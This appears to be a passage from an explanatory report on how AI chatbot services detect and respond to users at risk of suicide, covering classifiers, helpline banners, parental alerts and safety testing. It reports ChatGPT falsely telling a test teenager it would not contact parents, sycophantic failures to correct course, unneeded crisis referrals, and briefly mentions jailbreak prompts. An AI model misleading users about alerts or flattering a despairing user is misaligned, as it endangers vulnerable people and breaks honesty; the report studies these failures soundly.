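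Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which the service acts. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more people. The right choice depends on what the service does next. Let *p* be the probability that a message is relevant, *B* the benefit of acting when it is, and *C* the harm of acting when it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

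Suppose a helpline banner does 100 units of good for someone who needs it and 1 unit of harm to someone who doesn't. The service should show it whenever *p*, the probability that the user needs it, is above 1 ÷ 101, or about 1 per cent. Staff who intervene read a private conversation and may contact somebody about it. If a mistaken intervention does 50 units of harm and a needed one still does 100 units of good, the threshold rises to 50 ÷ 150, or about 33 per cent. These numbers are invented, but any plausible values would put the threshold for staff intervention well above the one for a banner.

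More flags also take more staff time to review. If each flag takes five minutes, reviewers need 870 hours for 10,445 flags and about 121 hours for 1,450 flags, and they find the same 450 messages either way.

An unneeded banner may do more than one unit of harm in some products. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of real conversations with a mental health chatbot called Ash, instructed its model judge that "False positives are deeply harmful", explaining that a mistaken flag is jarring for someone who isn't suicidal and damages their trust. This was an instruction and not a measurement, but it gives developers a good reason to ask users how the banner affected them.

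Using two classifiers in sequence can reduce false alarms without running the slower one on every message. For self-harm, OpenAI first runs a small, fast classifier with high recall, then has a slower reasoning model review the messages it selects. Suppose the first classifier has 95 per cent recall and a 2 per cent false-positive rate. Of the million messages, it passes on 475 relevant ones and 19,990 others. If the second model keeps 95 per cent of the relevant messages and 5 per cent of the rest, it flags about 451 relevant messages and 1,000 others. Precision is again about 31 per cent, and the slower model has processed only 2 per cent of the messages. The second model cannot recover the 25 relevant messages that the first one missed, so the first classifier's threshold should be low.

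### Classifiers that read the policy

A traditional classifier learns from thousands of messages that people have labelled as safe or unsafe, and has to infer the rule from those labels because it isn't given the policy. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of reasoning models that anyone can download. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the developer supplies a written policy along with the content, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before it gives a verdict. The developer can change the rule by editing the policy text.

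OpenAI made them by further training its open gpt-oss models. It had first developed the approach in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, the second-stage reviewer for self-harm. OpenAI trained that tool by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. In some launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16 per cent of total computing power on safety reasoning.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends writing a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and short examples of borderline cases. It advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and asks writers to state which rule takes precedence when rules conflict. The best length in early testing was 400 to 600 tokens, or very roughly 300 to 450 words. The five-clause rule on suicide would fit, with room for definitions and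 a few examples. Running a draft policy through the model before adopting it is a quick way for a policy team to find the kind of gaps that Ana and Ben found by hand.

In March, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced a set of ready-made policies in this format. Common Sense Media and everyone.AI, an organisation that studies how AI affects children, advised on what to cover and on difficult cases. The first release covered graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent role-play, and age-restricted goods.

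Suicide and self-harm are not among the six headings, so a company that adopted all six for a homework app would still have to write its own rule for responding to a suicidal teenager. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and says they don't reflect the full extent of its internal ones. Since then, everyone.AI has written its own policy on exclusivity and overreliance. These patterns will be harder for a classifier to detect, because dependence on a chatbot develops over weeks and may not show in any single message.

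### Which kind works better

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model was right 46.3 per cent of the time on an internal test, and Safety Reasoner 52.2 per cent. These scores understate how accurate the models were on each policy, because the test gave them several policies at once and counted an answer as right only if it was right for all of them. A model that got each of five policies right 86 per cent of the time would get all five right only 47 per cent of the time, if its errors were unrelated.

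A newer comparison favours trained classifiers more strongly. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, tested a classifier that their company, Reflection, had trained on about 167,000 records. It scores a message on 14 kinds of harm without reading a policy or writing any text. They compared it with models that read the same policy as a prompt:

| Model | F1, users' requests | F1, chatbot's replies | Harmful requests caught at a 5% false-positive limit | Computing per item |
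|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard (trained) | 88.8% | 89.0% | 78.6% | 1× |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 74.7% | 64.7% | 62.3% | 3.2× |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 80.3% | 46.6% | 5.3× |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.1% | 78.6% | 66.1% | 14.2× |

DeepSeek nearly matches the trained classifier on F1 for requests but falls far behind under a limit on false positives. Ovalle and colleagues explain that reasoning models tend to give scores very close to 0 or 1, even when they are wrong. With few scores in between, a stricter threshold also discards many real violations. This is a serious drawback for a developer who wants a low threshold for a banner and a high one for staff.

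On self-harm, Iris caught 70 of 93 harmful requests and 69 of 74 harmful replies at the same 5 per cent limit on false alarms. The best rivals caught 64 of the requests and 38 of the replies. But Reflection wrote the policy, trained Iris on it and built the benchmark around it. On public benchmarks, after the researchers removed items whose labels conflicted with their policy, the best reasoning models did about as well as Iris. A 5 per cent limit is far too loose for live chat, where it would allow about 50,000 false alarms per million messages. Ordinary traffic does, however, contain fewer borderline messages than the benchmark.

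Models that read the policy are easier to revise, at least in principle. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models the rules of the social network Bluesky in varying detail. Adding detailed enforcement rules roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and improved F1 by up to 25 per cent. Showing the best model past decisions instead of rules gave almost the same F1 (0.59 against 0.60) but cost about three times as much. Precise wording therefore seems to help software as well as human reviewers.

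The best model in that study still had a precision of only 0.55 and a recall of 0.67 on randomly chosen posts, 2.7 per cent of which were unsafe. If only 0.05 per cent had been unsafe, its precision would have been about 0.02 at the same error rates.

A model won't necessarily follow an edit to its policy text. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested image classifiers on pictures that one policy allows and another forbids, and found that many could recognise risky content but didn't reliably follow a changed policy. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), a model trained under a very permissive or very strict policy did much worse when tested under others. Both studies concern images, so text classifiers may cope better, but a developer should still rerun its tests after every change of wording.

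The choice may become less stark, because the model described in *Shieldstral* (2026) is adjustable and needs little computing power. It takes a written question about a safety concern and returns a single score without generating an explanation. However, it caught only 40.4 per cent of harmful requests in Ovalle and colleagues' test at the 5 per cent limit. For suicide, it is sensible at present to screen messages with a trained classifier and use a policy-reading model to check the ones it selects.

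### Why long conversations are hard

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number when someone first mentioned suicide, but after many more messages it might give an answer that broke the rules.

A language model writes each reply as a continuation of everything before it, including its own earlier replies. Anthropic notes that a model tends to stay consistent with those replies, so a conversation that has already gone wrong is harder to correct. The system prompt also becomes a smaller part of the text as the conversation grows. A classifier that reads one message at a time can't take earlier signs of despair into account.

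Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, measured how detection changes with conversation length. They inserted 400 statements, some expressing suicidal ideation and some not, up to 200 turns into transcripts of five real therapy conversations and three synthetic ones. Forty-nine language models and eight clinicians then judged whether each statement showed suicidal ideation. The models made about 1.4 million judgements.

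Detection worsened in every model family as conversations got longer. Larger and newer models did better but still declined, while the clinicians' average F1 was 0.86 both at the start and after 200 turns. Eight of the nine proprietary models still beat the clinicians at 200 turns, but the decline is a reason to test models in conversations of realistic length. The task was only to classify a statement, and a model that detects suicidal ideation may still reply badly.

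Kalinich and colleagues tested 12 of the best models at up to 1,500 turns and found that the decline depended on the content of the earlier conversation, not just its length. Adversarial content caused the largest drop. Repeating the instructions in therapy conversations raised F1 by a median of 0.12 and recovered 89 per cent of the loss, but in adversarial ones it recovered only 38 per cent. A developer could easily apply this by restating the rule on suicide at intervals.

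Gathering the user's earlier statements in one place may help too. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, wrote eight sequences of five messages in which the risk of suicide increased, and gave them to ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao. The chatbots urged suitable real-world help in time in 12 of 24 ordinary conversations, and in 21 of 24 cases when the researchers put all the user's statements so far into a single prompt. That prompt also told the chatbot to consider everything in it, which may account for part of the gain. The effect differed greatly between products, and ChatGPT did equally well both ways.

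### Safety summaries

OpenAI's safety summaries, announced in May 2026, apply a similar idea across separate chats. If someone describes a plan to die, a model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note about that chat. If the same person asks an ordinary-looking question in a new chat two days later, ChatGPT can use the note to recognise what the question might mean, and withhold details or steer the person towards support.

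OpenAI says it keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, not to personalise replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note, how much of the past to include and how long ChatGPT should take it into account. ChatGPT could miss a returning crisis if a note expires too soon, or keep treating someone as unwell after they have recovered if it lasts too long.

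OpenAI reported that safe responses to suicide and self-harm improved by 50 per cent in long single conversations after it changed its policies and training. They improved by 39 per cent across separate conversations on GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. Both figures come from internal tests that imitate high-risk situations.

OpenAI gave no starting rates. A 50 per cent improvement most naturally means that the share of safe responses became one and a half times as large, for instance by rising from 60 to 90 per cent. In that case, the share can't have started above 67 per cent, or above 72 per cent for the 39 per cent gain, since it can't exceed 100. If OpenAI instead meant that unsafe responses fell by half, the safe share could have risen from 90 to 95 per cent. In October 2025, OpenAI had estimated that its models were over 95 per cent reliable in a different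 set of difficult long conversations. The new tests were presumably harder, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

The announcement also omits how often the system writes a note about someone who was never at risk. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An average of 4.34 could mean that most notes had a trivial flaw, or that five in six were perfect and the rest got the lowest possible score. A note that wrongly recorded a friend's crisis as the user's could affect the user's later chats until the note expired.

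## What the service does when a user seems to be in danger

When a service detects that a user is in danger, it can respond in six ways, listed here roughly from mildest to strongest.

| Step | Who decides | What others learn | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive reply | The model | Nothing | The reply misses the danger or shuts the person out |
| Helpline banner | A classifier | Nothing, unless the user makes contact | It appears at the wrong times, or the user ignores it |
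| Live handover to a counsellor | Ideally the user | Whatever the user agrees to pass on | No counsellor is free, or the user leaves during the switch |
| Staff review | A classifier picks the chat and staff judge it | Reviewers may read the chat | The review comes too late, or strangers read something private |
| Alert to a parent or trusted contact | Usually staff | One person learns the general reason | That person is away, reacts badly or is the danger |
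| Call to emergency services | Staff | Responders need a name and a location | Police frighten someone who was safe, or go to the wrong address |

At OpenAI and Meta, staff review a chat about self-harm before the company alerts a parent. The parent doesn't see the conversation, so the reviewers may learn more about what the child said than the parent does.

### Replies and banners

The weakest supportive reply refers the person elsewhere and does nothing more, much as Meta's interim rule for teenagers did in 2025. Meta seems to be softening that approach. Its *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) says more than 75 clinicians who specialise in teenagers' mental health reviewed its chatbot's replies to hundreds of prompts. Meta is using their comments to make the chatbot acknowledge feelings and avoid ending the conversation too abruptly.

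Anthropic shows a banner when a conversation touches on emotional distress, suicidal thoughts or self-harm, according to its *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*. The banner offers nearby helplines from ThroughLine's directory and a safety-plan tool from Koko, a non-profit that builds free mental health tools. Users can dismiss the banner without affecting their account, and Anthropic sends nothing from the conversation to the helpline or Koko.

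After a banner appears, the next one won't appear for about two hours. This spares a novelist constant interruptions, but someone who dismisses the banner while mildly upset could become suicidal 40 minutes later and not be shown another. Claude's reply then has to give the crisis line number.

Koko's safety plan takes about five minutes to complete, and Anthropic advises users to make it when they feel a little steadier. It does not include the clinician or follow-up calls that were part of the package Stanley and colleagues tested.

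A banner also has to appear in the right conversations. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases from 21 fields of medicine. The researchers ran each case under 16 conditions, varying details such as the patient's race or whether relatives played down the symptoms, which gave 960 responses.

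When patients described suicidal thoughts, the crisis message appeared unpredictably. It appeared more often when they mentioned no specific method than when they did, even though a specific method usually suggests greater danger. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, called this failure "the most alarming" in an interview for the Fox News article *ChatGPT could miss your serious medical emergency, new study suggests*. The detector may have reacted to familiar general phrases and treated more detailed messages as ordinary medical questions.

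Only some of the 960 responses concerned suicide. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (2026) also notes that the researchers tested the tool at a single point in time. The study is therefore good evidence that the banner had a fault, but it doesn't show how often the banner fails now. A developer could look for the same fault with little effort by writing pairs of messages that differ only in severity and checking that the banner never appears for the milder one alone.

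Anthropic's banner does not connect the user directly to a counsellor. The user has to call, text or open the helpline's own chat, then explain everything again to someone who hasn't seen the conversation. This protects privacy but is hard for a person in crisis. A live handover could spare them that effort if the service asked before passing anything on and a counsellor was free, though Anthropic warns that helplines sometimes have waiting times. The users in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey were split over being connected to a human at once, so a chatbot should offer a handover rather than impose one.

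### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced alerts to parents, which work only if a parent and a teenager have linked their accounts. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, trained reviewers decide whether a conversation shows a serious concern about self-harm or disordered eating. If it does, the parent gets an email, text or app notification that describes the type of concern but includes no part of the chat. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does, OpenAI tells the parent, but the alerts stop.

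In July 2026, Meta began alerting parents to teenagers' self-harm chats with AI if the parents use Instagram's supervision tools and live in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia or Canada. A dedicated AI system looks for chats in which a teenager makes a clear reference to hurting themselves, "even if that reference is subtle", which leaves much to interpretation. A person reviews every flagged chat, and Meta alerts the parent even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. The alert leaves out the teenager's exact words and includes advice on raising the subject, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with AI*.

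For adults, OpenAI lets the user choose who hears. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person, and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation.
3. Trained staff review the case. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
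4. If the staff agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message with the general reason and a suggestion to check in.

OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* adds that unless the user has received the warning in step 2, the conversation won't go to human review and the contact won't hear anything. The warning seems the best part of the design because it gives people a chance to tell someone themselves. Varadarajan and colleagues found that people whose chatbot had suggested a friend or relative were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted. The warning may also make some people close the chat.

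In its guide to parental controls, OpenAI doesn't promise to warn teenagers that a parent may receive an alert. In a test by the Youth AI Safety Institute, ChatGPT told a supposed 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact parents, although the account was linked to a parent's and alerts were on. A teenager who believed this and then faced a worried parent would have good reason not to confide in anyone again. ChatGPT should say at the first sign of danger that a parent may be alerted.

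### Whether the alerts arrive

The Youth AI Safety Institute assessed ChatGPT for Teens and found that ChatGPT's safeguards had failed to alert parents, Chakarian reported in the Los Angeles Times in October 2026.

The Institute's testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, gave the users teenage ages and linked each account to a parent's. They then played four invented teenagers in crisis over suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Each conversation lasted a set time, from under five minutes to an hour. None of the conversations produced an alert, although all were explicit from the first few exchanges.

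OpenAI objected that the alerts weren't active yet. It told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours first, and has since added this delay to a help page. The company says in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) that most of the testing may have finished before activation was complete. The Institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. The Institute stands by its interpretation, but doesn't say how many accounts were in each group.

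That number makes a large difference. Suppose alerts reach parents in 22 per cent of conversations like these. The chance that 12 tests in a row produce none is

0.78¹² ≈ 0.05, or one in 20.

Twelve valid failures would therefore be fairly strong evidence that alerts arrive less than about a fifth of the time. If only four accounts had been linked for long enough, four failures would rule out only alert rates above about 53 per cent, because 0.47⁴ is also about 0.05. A system that alerted parents in a third of such conversations would still produce no alerts in four tests about one time in five.

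The Institute did receive four alerts in its other tests, all on accounts it had used for weeks. Before ChatGPT for Teens launched, testers sent 990 prompts from one linked account. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of these called for crisis resources. Two alerts arrived, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another account, including 251 that called for crisis resources. Two alerts arrived within an hour of the testers raising the subjects. Neither showed the parent when the conversation had taken place, and no more arrived as the testers continued.

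The Institute concludes from this that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager says. That may be right, but the older accounts also differed in other ways. They had been linked for longer and had sent far more crisis messages, any of which could have triggered an alert. They were also paid accounts, while the new ones were free. A better test would be to open identical accounts, wait a day after linking them, and vary only the earlier conversations.

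Even if OpenAI's explanation is correct, a parent who links accounts because they are afraid for their child that night will get no alerts for the first few hours. The app should display a notice about this delay when parents link accounts.

The Institute also checked whether ChatGPT's replies pointed to help. It used 201 prompts that psychiatrists had marked as needing a crisis resource, and ran them before and after the launch:

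| The reply mentioned | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| A trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

For prompts about suicide and self-harm, the share of replies with a hotline fell from 88 to 77 per cent after the launch, while the share with any resource stayed at 88 per cent. As the Institute reports in its summary, ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals after the launch, but it had missed 23 per cent before, so the fall in hotline mentions is more worrying. Nearly every reply to these prompts contained a question before the launch, compared with 13 per cent afterwards, so ChatGPT had less chance to find out whether a teenager was safe.

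ChatGPT also gave crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, though the experts judged that none of these prompts needed them. A teenager who gets a crisis referral after asking about concentration may stop reading such referrals.

The Institute acknowledges that OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not have caused these changes. It also didn't measure how well its scorers agreed. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI replied that its own larger data show more hotline resources displayed to under-18s over the period. Both findings could be true, because the Institute measured a share of replies to fixed prompts, whereas the number of displays can rise if more teenagers use ChatGPT or mention suicide.

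Common Sense Media, the Institute's parent organisation, receives money from OpenAI, which if anything would give the Institute a reason to be lenient. By comparison, when testers made similar disclosures to AI mental health apps designed for teenagers, a parent or guardian received a phone call within 15 minutes. The Institute accepts that a service as large as ChatGPT may need a different mechanism.

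### The dispute over alerts

The case for alerts is that a parent or friend can do things that software can't, such as sit with the person or take them to a doctor. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) accepts that the company will sometimes raise a false alarm, but argues that alerting a parent is better than staying silent. Meta calls its cautious threshold "the right starting point".

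Arthur Evans, the psychologist who heads the American Psychological Association, says in OpenAI's announcement that social connection protects people in distress, and that choosing a trusted person in advance can make it easier to reach out while preserving the user's autonomy. His argument supports the opt-in design for adults more clearly than it supports alerts that a teenager may not expect. Larry Magid of ConnectSafely, an online safety organisation, backs Meta's parental alerts but insists that teenagers have a right to privacy. Both statements appear in the companies' own announcements, so they are weak evidence of what professionals in general think.

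Therapists also sometimes have to break confidence, though Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) points out that ChatGPT wasn't bound by the same mandatory reporting rules. A therapist can usually discuss the decision with the teenager first and may know the family, while a reviewer at OpenAI or Meta has to judge mostly from text.

The most serious objection concerns teenagers who aren't safe at home. One of the Institute's invented teenagers was a 14-year-old whose mother had died and who lived with an abusive father. She told ChatGPT that he would harm her if it contacted him. The Institute counted the missing alert as a failure in her case too. But a working alert would presumably have gone to her father, and leaving out the transcript wouldn't have protected her.

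OpenAI's other safeguards help more when the parent is not a danger to the teenager. For example, OpenAI tells parents to ask about immediate safety and listen without judgement. But a teenager can link to only one parent or guardian, so there is no second adult to notify if that one is dangerous. A developer could let teenagers name another adult when they link accounts. It could also instruct reviewers not to alert a parent when the chat suggests abuse at home, and to consider contacting child protection services instead.

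Loss of trust is harder to measure. Some teenagers talk to a chatbot because it won't tell their parents, and an alert may teach them to hide their feelings or use another service. The risk is greater if the alert was mistaken and the parent responds by taking away the phone. This risk counts against Meta's rule of alerting parents whenever intent is ambiguous, but it doesn't justify abandoning alerts for explicit plans. A reviewer could have the chatbot ask a direct question first, unless the danger seems immediate.

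Alerts also miss the many families who don't use parental supervision tools. When Meta announced alerts about Instagram searches in February 2026, Josh Golin of the children's advocacy group Fairplay told Fortune (2026) that the company was "shifting the burden to parents". He argued that children deserve protection whether or not their parents use these tools. This also applies to chatbots, since a teenager whose parents never link an account still depends on the reply and the banner.

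### Calling emergency services

An emergency call is the only step that can bring trained help to someone who can't or won't contact anyone. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it was working out when to call the police or other emergency services, for example if it detects an imminent threat to life and can't reach a parent. In July 2026 Meta said it was building a way to alert emergency services when an adult's or teenager's chat with Meta AI suggests an imminent risk of suicide.

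Meta has done this for years with posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 referrals worldwide in 2025. In its announcement, Meta doesn't say how many of the people referred were in danger, how many received care or how often responders found nothing wrong. People usually write posts for others to read, whereas someone writing to a chatbot may expect nobody to see their messages.

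Police who arrive without warning can frighten or humiliate a person in distress, and the encounter can turn violent. Attempting suicide is also still a crime in some countries. A developer should therefore call emergency services only when the danger is immediate, urge the user to call first if there is time, and choose a mental health crisis team over police where one exists. It should also tell users in advance that it may make such a call.

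### What is known about results

The companies' figures mostly count their own actions. Meta's 19,000 referrals and OpenAI's increase in hotline displays don't show whether anyone got help. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports "encouraging engagement" with parental controls but gives no numbers. In August 2026 Torney and Radesky listed what outsiders still didn't know about the alerts, including how many families had linked accounts, how long alerts took to arrive and how often the system failed to send them.

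Anthropic tells users that crisis counselling consistently reduces distress, but studies of telephone support cannot establish a claim that strong. The closest evidence on whether a banner leads people to call is discouraging. Varadarajan and colleagues found no detectable link between a chatbot suggesting professional or crisis support and users contacting a professional.

Developers could find out more without reading more chats. ThroughLine could count how many people open its directory from a banner, and helplines could ask callers where they found the number. A developer could also randomly show people in crisis one of two wordings of the banner and compare how many make contact, though it would be wrong to withhold a helpline from any of them for an experiment. To learn whether the contact helped, someone would have to follow up with callers who agreed to it.

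OpenAI and Meta could ask parents a week after an alert whether it was accurate and how the conversation with their teenager went. They could also publish the share of teenagers who unlink their accounts or leave supervision soon after an alert, which would be fairly direct evidence of lost trust.

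## Testing the policy before release

Before a model is released, its developer can learn how it treats people in crisis only from test conversations. These range from single invented messages to real conversations that had already gone wrong. A model can respond well to nearly all the invented messages and still fail on most of the real conversations.

### From single messages to real conversations

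Single-turn tests are the easiest to run. They show whether the model follows the basic rule, but not whether it will still follow it after 50 messages or detect a danger that the user reveals a little at a time.

Anthropic uses multi-turn tests to check, for example, whether Claude asks clarifying questions and avoids both refusing too much and sharing too much. In a static multi-turn test, the developer fixes the dialogue in advance and grades one reply at the end. The user's lines stay the same whatever the model writes, so the test can't show how a cold reply early on would affect the rest of the conversation.

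When a model plays the user in a test, each new message depends on the chatbot's last reply, so one bad reply can make the rest of the conversation worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, explains that these "dynamic" tests can reveal problems that emerge only over a long exchange. But a model playing a suicidal person may not write much like one.

Testing with real conversations avoids that problem. Anthropic takes conversations about suicide, self-harm and mental health struggles that people have shared with it, and has a new model take over partway through, a method called prefilling. The new model treats the earlier replies as its own, though older Claude models wrote them and some are poor. The test therefore measures whether a model can recover from poor replies, not how often it would give them. The real person never sees the new reply, so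 nobody learns whether it would have helped.

In December 2025 Anthropic published the share of appropriate responses on three of these tests:

| Test | Opus 4.1 (older) | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Multi-turn scenarios | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Real conversations continued from the middle | 36% | 73% | 91% |

On single messages, Opus 4.1 was 1.4 percentage points behind Opus 4.5. The gap was 30 points in multi-turn scenarios and 55 in continued conversations. A developer who tested only single messages would have thought the older model almost as good. Anthropic thinks its newer models do better in longer conversations partly because they can acknowledge what users believe without reinforcing it.

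Anthropic considers the continued conversations harder than the multi-turn scenarios, but Opus 4.5 scored higher on them. Because the two tests use different conversations, this doesn't show that Opus 4.5 recovers from bad conversations better than it handles new ones. Scores in the table are comparable only within a row.

Sycophancy tests can give very different results on simulated and real conversations. When another model acted out worrying scenarios over dozens of exchanges, Opus 4.5 scored at least 70 per cent lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1. But when Anthropic had Opus 4.5 continue older real conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, it corrected course appropriately only 10 per cent of the time. The smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37 per cent of the time. Anthropic didn't choose the conversations for having gone wrong, so some may have needed no correction. Anthropic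 also says it trained Opus 4.5 to push back less because users can find pushback excessive. A model that rarely disagrees may also fail to challenge a despairing user's belief that nothing will ever improve.

Anthropic ran its suicide and self-harm tests without Claude's system prompt, to see the model's underlying tendencies. OpenAI tests its models without most of the filters around them. This is reasonable, because other companies' apps may not have those protections. But the scores don't measure the finished product, which may do better.

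### Why developers choose hard cases

In October 2025, OpenAI scored its GPT-5 models on deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The updated version got 91 per cent and the previous one 77. OpenAI chose difficult conversations because its models had come close to perfect scores on earlier tests, so those tests no longer showed whether a new model was better.

The statistics support this choice. A developer needs about 23,500 conversations with each of two models to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. For the same chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 77 and 91 per cent, it needs about 100 with each.

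Hard cases reveal little about everyday failure, and they can also favour the newer model, because OpenAI builds many of its tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly. If two models each mishandled 10 per cent of conversations, and their errors were unrelated, a test made up entirely of the first model's failures would score the first at zero and the second at about 90 per cent, though they are equally good. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it expected older models to do worse on its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, because it had designed the prompts to defeat those models. Some of the gain from 77 to 91 per cent may have the same cause.

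OpenAI has developed a method called deployment simulation to estimate how often a model will fail in everyday use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes how the company sampled past ChatGPT conversations, had the new GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite only the last reply in each, and used software to label the results. OpenAI forecast that disallowed replies on mental health would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent and that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent.

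These forecasts are far more informative about ordinary use than a score on hard cases, but they are rough. OpenAI sampled only users who let it use their conversations to improve its models, and left out conversations with images. It checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5, whose real rates it already knew. The median error was a factor of 1.2, and errors were larger in rarer categories. About one comparison in ten would pass OpenAI's significance threshold by chance. The new model writes only one reply, so the simulation can't show how the conversation would have continued.

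### The system cards of 2026

The August card contained OpenAI's first published tests of how its models treat users under 18. They use some of its most challenging examples from real use, and grade replies against the stricter rules for teenagers. The table gives the share of replies that complied:

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% |
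| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% |

OpenAI highlights gains on age-restricted goods and sexual content, but also reports no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 versions. These statements are hard to reconcile with the table unless the tests were small. A rise from 63.5 to 80.8 per cent would normally be significant if each model had answered more than about 50 prompts. OpenAI does not give sample sizes beside the scores, though it could easily add them.

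The same card shows that testing with simulated users can reveal a decline that a standard test misses. On the standard self-harm test, which grades one final reply, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.4 per cent, almost the same as its predecessor's 93.7. In conversations with adversarial simulated users, the share of replies that complied with the policy fell from 96.7 per cent for the predecessor to 90.1 per cent for the new model, a statistically significant drop that tripled the failure rate.

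Those percentages are shares of individual replies. If failures were independent, a conversation with ten replies would contain at least one failure 65 per cent of the time for the new model and 29 per cent for the old one. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make the true shares lower. OpenAI should also report the share of conversations with at least one failure, because users experience whole conversations.

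OpenAI released the model despite the drop. It said it had seen no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm when it tried the model with live users, and it promised to investigate why the two results differed. The live result is a legitimate reason for the release, since the simulated users were deliberately adversarial. But OpenAI gave no figures for the live experiment, so outsiders can't judge whether it was large enough to detect a change in such rare conversations.

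For sexual content involving minors, GPT-5.6 Sol complied with the policy in 92.2 per cent of hard cases, against 93.9 per cent for its predecessor, a difference that OpenAI doesn't consider significant. This is the policy's strictest prohibition, yet the model alone broke it in about one hard case in 13, and the filters around the model have to catch those violations.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. By then OpenAI had built its under-18 safety training into the model's main post-training, and it reports better results than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains again in eating disorders and age-restricted goods. OpenAI ran these tests with the protections for teenagers switched on, so the results do not cover teenagers whom it has mistaken for adults.

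OpenAI also tested Astra on conversations where the danger is clear only when the messages are read together. It reports significant gains on these conversations and fewer refusals of harmless requests. Publishing both results is good practice because a model can improve on one measure by getting worse on the other.

These tests now seem to be routine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October, both have sections on users under 18 and on simulated mental health conversations. Voice also needs its own tests. In tests built for speech, OpenAI found that its GPT-Live-1 voice model scored higher than the earlier voice mode on self-harm (96 per cent against 89) but lower on emotional reliance (82 per cent against 88).

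### VERA-MH, step by step

VERA-MH, the suicide-risk test from Spring Health, is open source, so anyone can examine the parts that OpenAI and Anthropic keep private. Belli and colleagues describe four steps:

1. Clinicians set the mix of 100 personas: 30 each at high, medium and low risk of suicide, and 10 at no risk as a control group. The team assigns other traits at random, such as age, isolation and how openly the person talks about suicide. Language models draft the biographies and some typical phrases, and clinicians check them.
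2. A language model plays each persona in two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot. It may leave if it expects no more useful information, and many simulated users left in apparent frustration.
3. A model judge answers up to 35 questions about each conversation, most of them yes or no. They cover whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it, guided the person to human care, was supportive, and respected the limits of an AI.
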